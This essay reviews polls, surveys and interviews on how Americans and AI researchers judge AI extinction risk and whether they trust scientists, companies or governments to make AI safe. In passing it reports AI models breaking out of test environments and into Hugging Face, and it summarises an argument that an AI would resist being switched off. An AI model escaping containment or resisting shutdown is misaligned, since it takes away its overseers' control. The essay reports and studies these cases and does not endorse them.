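Comparing the public's estimates with the median of 5% from AI researchers, as people often do, can mislead because the surveys asked different questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked each researcher one of three similar questions. All three covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, while Rethink Priorities asked the public only about extinction. Only one of the three asked about a fixed period, the next 100 years, and another was limited to disasters caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI.

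The 5% comes from the version with neither limit, which 1,321 researchers answered. Their mean was 16.2%, so their answers were skewed too. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience nearly the same question, and the 89 people who answered before the talk gave a mean of 50.5%. But this version assumed largely unimpeded development, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their answers don't show what the general public thinks.

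The Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same questions of the public, experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting contests. In the 2022 tournament, the public were the college graduates described above. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers that members of the public, AI experts and superforecasters gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The table gives the median answers.

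| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 (asked in 2022) | 2% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 (2022) | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| Year of human extinction (2022) | 2500 | 6261 | 15,000 |
| Chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 (2026) | 35% | 62% | 70% |

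How worried the public is compared with the experts depends on the disaster in question. The graduates' estimate of extinction risk from AI was close to the experts' and several times the superforecasters'. The public's estimate for the smaller disaster was about half of the others'. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and people outside those fields may not have considered either.

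The Forecasting Research Institute compared predictions from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both did much better than educated members of the public, although both underestimated AI progress. This is a reason to give the public's numbers less weight as forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the short-term questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk, so that accuracy does not help in choosing between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. At the time of Karger's interview, the institute had not repeated the test with odds and examples on either group. The experts' estimates might also fall if they had to answer in odds, though probably by less, since they are more used to thinking about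 these risks.

### AI among other problems

More people call AI a priority than rank it above all other issues. In the June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters a month later, in which 70% agreed with it. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed.

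The magazine The Argument asked voters for their two most important issues, and 6% included AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two. AI could have been third on their lists, so the magazine overstated the result when it wrote in its headline that they "don't care".

Allowing for rounding, voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two about as often as other voters did. If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% both thought so and left AI out of their top two, only about 2% thought so and included it. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else (about 4 voters in 73). Most of the voters who ranked AI highly must have had other reasons, which could include jobs or children's safety.

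AI also ranks low when people compare causes of extinction. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change. AI came last of the five named threats with 4%, behind asteroids and pandemics. About 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI, but this gap doesn't show that Republicans were more afraid of it, because Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change, which left fewer of them to choose anything else. The question also doesn't measure how large people think each risk is, since someone who thinks AI is quite dangerous would still choose nuclear war if they thought it slightly more so.

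The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants to raise awareness of existential risk, uses an open question that asks people to list three events, from most to least probable, that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. An answer counts if it mentions AI or something similar, such as "robots" or "computers", but not if it mentions only "technology". Each survey covers 300 English-speaking American adults on Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. The share naming AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in a later survey, after the hacking incidents of summer 2026.

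If the samples of 300 were random, the margin of error on the latest rise would be about 7 points, so the 10-point increase is probably more than chance. The 3-point rise between 2023 and 2024 could easily have been chance. The samples are not random, but the method was consistent, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single figure. The group does not consider the 34% very meaningful, because some participants gave careless or contradictory answers. It thinks faster AI progress and the summer's news may both have contributed to the rise.

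The April 2023 result also fits Rethink Priorities' poll from the same month. If 4% of people think AI is the most likely cause of extinction, 12% could plausibly put it in their top three.

Critics of the method objected that people may know the arguments about AI but leave it out because they think three other causes are more likely. The group replied that most people see extinction as almost absurd and rarely have three other serious candidates in mind. If so, some people who name AI may also find extinction absurd and name it just to give an answer. The question also brings up extinction, though not AI, so the 34% is not the share who think about AI catastrophe unprompted.

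The group has also asked people for probabilities but trusts those answers less, because many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even when they did not see AI as an existential risk.

### Why people who expect extinction may not rank AI highly

A voter who takes the danger seriously may still have more pressing problems. Pollsters try to capture this by asking people for their top two issues, but the answers don't show why people left AI out. Rethink Priorities found low everyday worry about AI in both its 2023 polls, but this result is ambiguous for a similar reason. The researchers pointed out that they had no figures on how much people worried about other issues, and people may normally worry only a little about any public problem.

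People might rank AI low partly because they think extinction is far off. Rethink Priorities' figures imply that more than half of those who thought extinction at least moderately likely within fifty years did not think it that likely within ten. These people might reasonably put other issues first for now. To show that distance in time is the reason, a pollster would have to ask the same people when they expect extinction and how high they rank AI.

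Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, and that the exceptions are software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. Jain compares the issue to abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights across the United States, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

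A test of campaign messages on 1,063 people gives this explanation some support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and that messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how stories of extinction relate to their own lives. The test can't distinguish between these three reasons.

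Politics may also keep AI from becoming a bigger issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. If so, the widening gap between the parties over AI could make it harder for campaigners to get worried people to act.

People might also hold back because they don't trust their own judgment. Kestin and Soares, unusually, asked about this. Before the talk, their audience's average confidence in its own estimates was 2.72 on a scale from 1 (a pure guess) to 5 (a firm and unchangeable view), and only 17% were very or completely confident. Yet 93% of the same people agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. However, people who spend an evening at a talk about AI and extinction may react to doubt differently from most voters.

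Broader opinions about AI seem fairly stable. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the same people said twice, about four months apart, what effect they thought AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. Their two sets of answers correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The correlation for how often they said they used AI was almost the same, at 0.66. The survey had no question about extinction, and opinions on that may be less settled.

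None of these surveys reports a measure of helplessness. Rethink Priorities found that everyday worry was more closely associated with expecting net harm from AI than with expecting extinction. It suggested that people may feel more able to act on a threat such as losing their job, and so spend more time thinking about how to adapt. It also offered the simpler explanation that a question about overall harm covers many more worries than one about extinction.

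These surveys also did not measure whether people believe someone else will handle the danger, and that belief does not easily explain the quarter of voters who think extinction likely but leave AI out of their top two. People who are confident that scientists will make AI safe in time should think extinction unlikely. They could consistently call it likely only if they meant "likely unless somebody acts".

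Confidence that scientists will make AI safe fits more easily with low estimates of catastrophe. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave as a reason for a lower probability that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Members of the public may similarly expect scientists to prevent a catastrophe. But the institute did not collect reasons from the college graduates it surveyed in 2022, so their 2% estimate could equally reflect doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to kill everyone.

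A pollster could separate these views by asking people for the chance of extinction twice, first with no conditions and then assuming that nobody finds a way to make AI safe. Someone who answered 3% and then 30% would be counting on a remedy to remove nine-tenths of the danger, while someone who answered 3% both times would not be counting on one.

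## Polls on trust in scientists, companies and governments to make AI safe

In 2023, 57% of Americans who had an opinion agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. In the same survey, only 27% trusted the creators of an AI to control every version of it. Few other poll questions come as close to measuring whether people expect someone to make AI safe, but neither mentions scientists. Polls that name scientists mostly ask whether people trust them, not whether people expect them to make AI safe.

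### Expecting humans to keep control

Both figures come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation, began in 2021. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 US adults in mid-2023 whether they agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". The 57% is the share who agreed at least somewhat, excluding people with no opinion. If one respondent in ten had no opinion, the share among all respondents would be about 51%.

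People could agree with this statement for different reasons. One may expect researchers to solve alignment, another may expect governments to ban dangerous systems, and a third may think anybody can unplug a computer. Only the first expects a scientific solution. The statement also doesn't specify whether people will gain control in time or whether they will use it.

Some respondents may have agreed out of habit. In the same survey, 71% agreed that they supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed that they opposed it, according to the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. Those shares total 108%, so some people probably agreed with both statements. The survey had no opposite version of the statement about control, so it is hard to tell how much this habit raised the 57%.

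In addition, 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. This can be consistent with believing that humanity can control AI, since misuse could also cause extinction, but it is a reason not to read the 57% as a sign of general confidence.

The question about creators set a much higher bar, because answering yes meant trusting that an AI's creators "can control all current and future versions of the AI". Someone who expected even one system to escape control decades from now should have answered no. Respondents could also answer not sure. The Sentience Institute reports that 27% of all respondents said yes, so the other 73% include people who were unsure. Even fewer, 23%, trusted the creators of large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to put safety over profits. Some people may therefore have doubted the creators' motives more than their skill.

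Answers to the two questions together suggest that between a quarter and a little over half of Americans expected humans to stay in control. That range is too wide to show whether most Americans held this view, and the answers were collected three years before AI companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. The institute described the 2023 questions as a one-time supplement. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave and another supplement in 2025 but gives no new figures on control.

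The choice of panel can also affect the results. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples from late 2024, one from the commercial panels that AIMS normally uses and one from Prolific, where the Existential Risk Observatory finds its respondents. The answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. Prolific users saw less risk in AI, even after adjustment for demographic differences, and 57% of them supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% of the other sample. Both samples were people who had signed up to take surveys, so the comparison can't show which was more accurate. But a nine-point gap between two polls can result from the choice of panel, without any change in opinion.

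### How AI scientists compare with other scientists

Researchers have measured opinions of AI scientists in more detail. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used a scale of 13 statements, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements fall into five groups, or factors:

- credibility, which covers competence, trustworthiness and shared values
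- prudence, which includes avoiding unintended consequences
- freedom from bias
- self-correction
- benefit to the country and to people like the respondent

The respondents came from a probability panel of US adults. They rated climate science in November 2023, and AI science and science in general in February 2024 and February 2025. The table gives average scores for nine of the statements. Higher scores are always more favourable to the scientists.

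| Statement | AI science, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Scientists are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Scientists share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Their work avoids unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| They overcome their biases | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Their findings benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
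| Their mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| They take responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| They prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |

AI science scored below science in general on every statement. The gap was 0.59 points for trustworthiness but only 0.15 for catching mistakes. Americans apparently think AI scientists are about as good as other scientists at finding their own errors, but trust them much less.

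Walter and colleagues attribute the low overall rating of AI science to fear of unintended consequences. The statement about unintended consequences did get AI's lowest score, and the gap with science in general was wide, at 0.52 points. But the gaps for trustworthiness and for benefit to the respondent were slightly wider. On cutting corners, AI scientists scored almost the same as scientists in general (2.80 and 2.91). People seem to worry less about careless work than about its consequences and who benefits from it.

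Self-correction matters most to the expectation that scientists will make AI safe, because a field that finds and fixes its own mistakes has some chance of fixing a dangerous one. AI science scores nearly as well on this as science in general, but mainly because science in general scores poorly. On the three statements about self-correction, science in general scores between 2.96 and 3.37, close to the midpoint of 3. These scores should be much higher if many Americans were sure that scientists correct all their mistakes.

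The statement about catching mistakes also concerns peer review, in which scientists check each other's papers before publication. A person might expect reviewers to catch a faulty calculation without expecting anyone to catch a dangerous AI system before its release. So high marks for self-correction would have been only indirect evidence that people expect AI to be safe.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which ran the surveys, found that in 2024, 59% of respondents called scientists trustworthy, while 28% said so of AI scientists. Thirty-six percent had a great deal or a lot of trust in scientists to act in the best interest of people like them, compared with 12% for AI scientists and 41% for medical scientists. And 59% agreed that AI science "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones", while 9% disagreed.

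Beyond the 28%, many respondents probably took neither side on whether AI scientists are trustworthy, so the other 72% should not all be counted as distrustful. The average score for trustworthiness in 2024 was 2.99, almost exactly the midpoint, which means disagreement roughly balanced agreement. It is also unclear whether respondents took "scientists studying AI" to mean university professors or the staff of companies like OpenAI, and people may trust one group far more than the other.

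Novelty and politics do not explain much of the distrust. Ratings of AI science barely changed between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI. In 2025 the average ratings of liberals and conservatives differed by 0.28 points for AI science and 0.85 points for science in general, compared with 1.32 points for climate science in 2023. Political ideology accounted for only 2% of the variation in ratings of AI science in 2025. These surveys came before September 2026, when Democrats and Republicans were further apart in their worry about AI, and their views of AI scientists may have diverged too.

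### Whether faith in science reduces fear of AI

If faith in science calms people's fear of AI, those who think most highly of science should see the least risk. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) provide data to test this in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2025 they surveyed 2,519 US adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison and divided them into three groups by how much authority they granted science, based on their trust in science as a source of knowledge, support for scientists' involvement in public decisions, and belief that science and technology benefit society. In the table, the percentages for high risk and high benefit combine the top two of five answers, and those for low risk combine the bottom two.

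| Authority granted to science | AI's risk to society is high | AI's risk to society is low | AI's benefit to society is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 52.9% | 11.3% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 44.4% | 14.4% | 22.1% |
| High | 48.4% | 17.5% | 36.6% |

People who granted science high authority were twice as likely as those who granted it little to expect large benefits from AI. But they were almost as likely to see a high risk, and those who granted it moderate authority saw less risk than either group. The three groups seem to have about 840 people each, because a simple average of their answers matches the overall results. In random samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 5 points. The 4.5-point difference between the low and high groups in seeing a high risk could be chance, but the 18.6-point difference in expecting large benefits is too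 large for that.

The link between authority and seeing benefit in AI is partly built into the measure, because people who say that science and technology benefit society score higher on authority and will naturally tend to say the same of AI. The results on risk don't have this problem, and they give little support to the idea that faith in science makes people calm about AI. At most, faith in science might explain the gap of about six percentage points in the share who saw little risk, which was 17.5% in the high group and 11.3% in the low group.

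The survey still can't rule out that faith in science reduces fear of AI. People who respect science may expect researchers to keep AI safe, which would lower their fear, but they may also pay more attention when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about extinction, which would raise it. If the two effects were equally strong, the groups would report similar views on AI risk even though faith in science was influencing them. Even a clear difference between the groups would not establish a cause, since education, income or a hopeful temperament could affect people's views of both science and AI.

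The question about risk to society also didn't mention catastrophe, so a person who thinks scientists will prevent extinction could still call AI very risky because of what it might do to jobs.

Another survey did find less concern among people with faith in science. In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 US adults to place themselves on a seven-point scale between the view that science "enables us to overcome almost any problem" and the view that it creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones. The question comes close to measuring the general optimism that might lead people to expect a scientific solution, but it doesn't mention AI.

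The researchers also asked how concerned people were about eight possible results of AI, again on a seven-point scale, and averaged the answers. They then estimated how concern varied with faith in science, holding constant gender, education, religiosity, use of AI and other factors. Concern was 0.17 points lower for each step towards the view that science overcomes problems. Over the six steps from one end of the scale to the other, the predicted difference is about one point. Average concern was 4.45, so even firm believers in science would typically be moderately concerned.

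None of the eight results was a catastrophe. They included election fakes, phone scams, robots caring for the elderly and robots teaching kindergarten. The closest to a loss of control was robots becoming conscious. Someone might think science can solve phone scams but have no idea whether it can control a superintelligence.

The different questions may explain why Palm and colleagues found a link with concern and Eom and colleagues found almost none with risk. One end of Palm and colleagues' scale is the view that science creates new problems, and people who hold that view would probably worry about a new technology. People at the other end may therefore be less concerned more because they aren't suspicious of science than because they are confident it will provide a remedy. A difference between panels is an unlikely explanation because both surveys used the same opt-in panel, Forthright,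 though they were 17 months apart.

Eom and colleagues also found a reason for calm unrelated to scientific progress. In their survey, 41.5% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. People who agree may see no control problem for scientists to solve, though they might still worry about misuse.

### Hope for AI in medical research

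In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a probability panel of Americans and found that 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries over the next ten years, while 16% expected a negative one. Of the 13 areas the center covered in two surveys that year, this was the only one in which optimists outnumbered pessimists. The next most favorable result was for the effectiveness of government services, with 24% positive and 31% negative. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive impact and 69% a negative one.

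Equal shares of Democrats and Republicans (57%) expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research. This expectation was much more common among people who use AI a lot (72%) than among those who don't use it (31%). But a person could expect AI to cure cancer and also expect systems capable of doing so to cause a catastrophe.

An experiment suggests that people are warier of scientific advances when AI is involved, even in medicine. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes how researchers randomly split about 1,500 members of a US probability panel into two groups. One group read excerpts from news articles about AI advances in linguistics, medicine and personal relationships, and the other read about advances in the same fields that did not involve AI. People trusted the AI advances much less. The gap was widest for relationships and narrowest for medicine.

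Random assignment means that the articles caused the difference, but the articles differed in more than whether they involved AI. In linguistics, for example, one group read about ChatGPT and the other about how babies learn language. Readers may have found the second topic less threatening than a new commercial product. A stricter test would describe the same discovery to both groups and tell only one that AI had made it.

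In medicine, the gap arose mainly because readers felt less excited about the AI advance. Fear played little part there, but it was the biggest factor in linguistics. This fits Annenberg's finding that people are most willing to welcome AI in medicine.

### Trust in companies and governments

Polls on trust in companies and governments bear on whether people expect anyone to apply what scientists discover, and most show little confidence.

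In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Another 21% had some trust, and only 3% trusted them a lot. The pollsters did not specify what the leaders would be trusted to do, so some respondents may have had safety in mind, and others jobs, electricity prices or the leaders' politics.

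Companies did much better in a poll a year earlier by Fathom, an American organisation that promotes new ways of overseeing AI. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) found that 50% of 2,036 Americans surveyed in August and September 2025 trusted tech companies to govern AI. Trust may have fallen after the hacking incidents of 2026, but the questions also differed. Fathom asked about companies and Quinnipiac asked about their leaders, and people can easily trust a company whose products work but dislike its leader.

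Fathom found that even fewer people trusted the federal government (35%), while 56% trusted independent experts. Only 43% were confident that government and tech companies could work together to regulate AI effectively. The 2023 AIMS survey produced a similar ranking. Of the six parts of the AI system it asked about, including companies, engineers and training data, people trusted governments least.

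Yet many people who doubt the government also want it to do more. In Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026, 68% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. Majorities of both Democrats (80%) and Republicans (58%) said it had done too little. These opinions are consistent, because someone can doubt that the government will regulate AI well and still want it to try if nobody else has the power to do so.

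Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of opinion research, concludes that people in the United States and Britain support regulation but trust neither tech companies nor governments to carry it out effectively on their own. It is therefore unlikely that most people hold the full expectation that scientists will make AI safe, though many could still believe that scientists will find a solution.

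Answers to general questions about whether AI is "safe" are also hard to interpret. According to Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), two-thirds of Americans do not trust AI to be safe, but one of the main reasons they gave was that it produces inaccurate information. Someone who gives that reason may be thinking of a chatbot's wrong answer and have no view on catastrophe.

### Scientists as gatekeepers

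In its 2025 poll, the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Respondents' top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, and the companies developing the technology came fourth. When asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, respondents favoured university AI researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, though one in five trusted nobody.

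This looks better for scientists than Annenberg's finding that only 28% of people call AI scientists trustworthy. But the institute asked people to choose among sources of guidance, while Annenberg asked them to judge one group, and university researchers can be the most trusted source on a list without being trusted much. The institute also specified researchers at universities, which removes the suspicion that they work for a company with something to sell.

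Trust varied somewhat with knowledge of what current AI systems can do, which the pollsters tested. Respondents with high scores trusted university researchers most, though 26% of them trusted no one. Those with low scores trusted university researchers, non-profit researchers, and the executives and engineers of AI companies equally, and tech companies were their top choice to decide on advanced AI. If some people assume that whoever builds AI will take care of its dangers, they may be more common among the low scorers, but that group made up only 15% of the sample.

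Support for safety checks is even broader. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. This support is more meaningful because the question mentioned a drawback. But slower development is hardly a drawback to the 77% who said in the same poll that they wanted companies to slow down or stop. The question also didn't specify who would set the standards, so the result doesn't show whether people want scientists to set them.

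People may demand safety standards because they expect companies to behave badly without them. The Future of Life Institute's poll asked both how people wanted companies to develop AI and what they thought would happen. It described "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best humans at almost all mental tasks. Of the respondents, 64% said either that such systems should never exist (30%) or that developers should first confirm that they can control them and make them safe (about a third).

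The pollsters found that 67% of respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI, while 64% wanted it banned or delayed until developers could show that it was safe. At least 31% must therefore have held both views. The most common prediction was that developers would build superhuman AI with minimal safeguards. Half of respondents predicted the same for "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals at a wide range of work.

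This is the clearest evidence in any of these polls that people can demand proof of safety without expecting to get it. It is also some of the best evidence that people do not widely assume the problem will be taken care of, since anyone sure of that would not predict minimal safeguards. However, respondents who predicted minimal safeguards were predicting what developers will do, and some may have thought that scientists would know how to make AI safe but that companies would ignore them.

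The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and the descriptions its pollsters showed respondents may have affected their answers. Respondents read that several companies intended to build superhuman AI, that progress towards it could be very rapid, that critics warned of extreme risks and that supporters expected enormous benefits. The descriptions did not mention research on keeping such systems safe. Mentioning it might have led more people to predict strong safeguards.

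## Interviews, focus groups and open-ended answers

When people explain in their own words why AI doesn't worry them, they seldom say that scientists will make it safe. They more often say that other problems matter more or that the danger is far off. AI researchers come closer to expecting a solution, but mostly after an interviewer raises the problem.

Open questions and interviews let people give reasons that pollsters didn't think to list. But most of the samples are small or made up of volunteers, so they show the range of reasons people have, not how common each one is in the population.

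### Why some people rejected the statement on extinction

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and that 26% disagreed. To learn why people disagreed, it recruited a new sample of 1,101 American adults on Prolific, showed them the same statement and asked them to explain their answers briefly. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted their explanations into themes and another, David Moss, reviewed the sorting. An explanation could fall under several themes, but only ones it explicitly mentioned.

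| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

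The statement's wording probably prompted many of the answers in the first row. It mentions pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to the comparison. Someone who objects on those grounds may still want governments to act on AI. But people also brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention, and several said it was more urgent. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half.

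About 30 people said that humans would control AI. Many of them seemed to think that people automatically control any machine they program. One wrote that AI "will only do as programed". Another, who admitted not fully understanding AI, didn't see why people couldn't just shut off the computer. A third thought that companies had already proved their control by filtering out illegal and sexual content. A smaller number relied on regulation to keep AI under control.

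Most of these people saw no problem to solve, so they were not predicting that anyone would solve a hard one. They also misunderstood how developers build AI. Developers train today's models on examples and feedback instead of writing out each behaviour, so OpenAI's models could break into Hugging Face in 2026 without anyone having programmed them to. The person who came closest to expecting a scientific solution thought AI "should be easy to program" to act responsibly. None of the ten answers that Rethink Priorities published under this theme mentions scientists or future research.

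The 74 or so people who said that AI was not a threat yet may have had an unstated expectation that scientists would make it safe. Moss noticed that many of them treated AI's current weakness as reason enough not to worry. One mentioned a phone assistant that couldn't reliably take down text messages. Their reasoning depends on a further belief, which might be that AI will stay weak for a long time or that people could solve the problem quickly once it became serious. The second belief is close to expecting a scientific solution, but nobody asked them which they had in mind.

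Few of the published answers use history as an argument, and none of those describe scientists removing a danger. One person recalled a false alarm, a research paper they wrote in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that people were still here 39 years later. Another person, who saw AI mainly as a benefit, thought that technology companies had failed to take responsibility for social media, but that people could control AI if they learned from such mistakes.

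The people who mentioned control made up less than 3% of the whole sample. Rethink Priorities did not code the explanations of people who agreed with the statement or took no side, and some of those people may also have expected a solution. A person could easily want the world to make AI safety a priority and believe that scientists will succeed if it does. Stated reasons are also limited evidence, because people may not know why they hold an opinion and may come up with a reason only when asked.

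### What the public fears, hopes for and demands

In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared 330 Americans' fears and hopes about AI with those of the 100 people *Time* magazine named the most influential in AI in 2023. They recruited the 330 on Prolific to match the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics, and asked them to write down their fears and hopes. They took those of the influential people from the magazine's interviews, then grouped each set into themes.

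Jobs came up most often among the public, with 144 mentions. The other main themes were better social services, especially medicine (74), irresponsible use of AI (66), higher productivity (65) and misinformation (55). On average, people rated their hope slightly above their fear. They hoped for cures, better diagnoses and less tedious work, but none of the main themes was a hope that scientists would make AI safe.

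The paper's abstract says the public fears AI getting out of control, but this fear is not among the five main themes. The paper reports 15 mentions of AI becoming uncontrollable, all from the most fearful of the white participants. Part of the claim may rest on a different task, in which participants compared pairs of the influential people's hopes and fears and chose where they would want money spent. The influential people whose views best matched these choices strongly emphasized control, including aligning AI with human values. Many people may therefore care about control when someone suggests it but seldom bring it up themselves, which would fit with voters ranking AI low among political issues.

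The influential people also offered little reassurance. Their most common themes were jobs (13 mentions), privacy (12) and irresponsible use (11). To address irresponsible use, they mostly wanted regulation, and one called for a global body to oversee AI research. The two sets of counts are only roughly comparable, because one comes from magazine interviews about people's achievements and the other from a form with a box for fears.

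*Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) collected spoken answers from 1,087 US adults between 23 March and 3 April 2026. The pollsters transcribed the recordings and sorted them into categories. The largest group, 33%, had mixed feelings but leaned towards concern, and the most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. A few people volunteered that even the builders of AI don't seem to feel in control of it, and people who think this are unlikely to be counting on those builders for a solution.

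The same poll quoted Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, as saying that AI endangers human civilisation, and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks. Most did not, and several pointed out the contradiction in warning about AI while building it. But a significant minority thought his intelligence and track record made him better placed than most. This is an argument from past success, although it concerns one businessman rather than science as a whole. It may also have more to do with liking Musk than with AI, since Slingshot Strategies found that people's opinions of Grok depended mainly on how they already felt about him.

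YouGov used an AI system to interview 1,184 members of its American panel between 15 and 30 April 2026. The participants had chosen to chat with an AI interviewer, so they were probably more comfortable with the technology than most people. The interviewer opened by asking what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, then adapted its questions to their answers, up to a limit of 12 questions. Software sorted the conversations into 13 themes. Everyday uses of AI came up in 63% of interviews, the responsibility of companies in 32%, work in 29% and long-term existential risk in 20%.

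That 20% is surprisingly high for an interview that began without mentioning danger, but the theme was broad and also included AI as a weapon and changes in who holds power. YouGov illustrated it with a quotation about AI affecting society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, which would not necessarily be a catastrophe. People who raised the theme came back to it nearly six times on average, perhaps because it worried them or because the interviewer kept asking about it.

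YouGov concluded that Americans want AI to stay firmly under human control. One man in his late twenties or early thirties said that AI should remain a tool so that humans stay in control of outcomes. Remarks like this are demands, and they don't show whether the speaker expects companies to meet them. The opening question also invited demands, and a person who is sure that scientists will make AI safe has little reason to bring it up with a chief executive.

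In a deliberative forum, people hear evidence and discuss it before giving their views, which could bring out assumptions that a short answer leaves hidden. Moreira and colleagues describe a national deliberation in Taiwan, in which members of the public used an online platform from Stanford University to discuss what the government should do about deepfakes. That discussion is a poor guide to what people would conclude about losing control of AI in the future, because deepfakes already exist and have identifiable victims. Moreira and colleagues also cite a study of internet users in India that combined a survey with long interviews and found more optimism about AI than is usual in the West. The reasons Americans give for being calm or worried may therefore not be the ones that matter most elsewhere.

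### How AI researchers answer the argument for danger

Most AI researchers don't work on safety, but they know far more about the technology than the public does. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed some of them about the risks of advanced AI in February and March 2022. Gates recruited them by emailing people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and spoke to each by video for 40 to 60 minutes (Gates, 2022). According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates interviewed 97 researchers, 92 chosen at random from the conferences' submissions and five found through recommendations.

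Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI that runs a company and has instructions to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Designers have trouble translating such wishes into the mathematical goals that AI systems pursue, and this may still be true when the systems are much more powerful. The second argument was that such a system would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach its goal once it is off.

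At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 researchers who responded to the first argument called it valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. For the second argument, 55 called it valid and 36 did not.

Several of the replies amount to expecting a scientific solution. *Interviews* lists, as the first reason for disagreement, that researchers will solve alignment in the normal course of developing AI. The list doesn't include counts, and the project's analysts warned that this category covered very different replies. At most 58 of the 97 researchers can have given this reason for rejecting the argument, and the true number is probably much lower, because there were at least four other common reasons.

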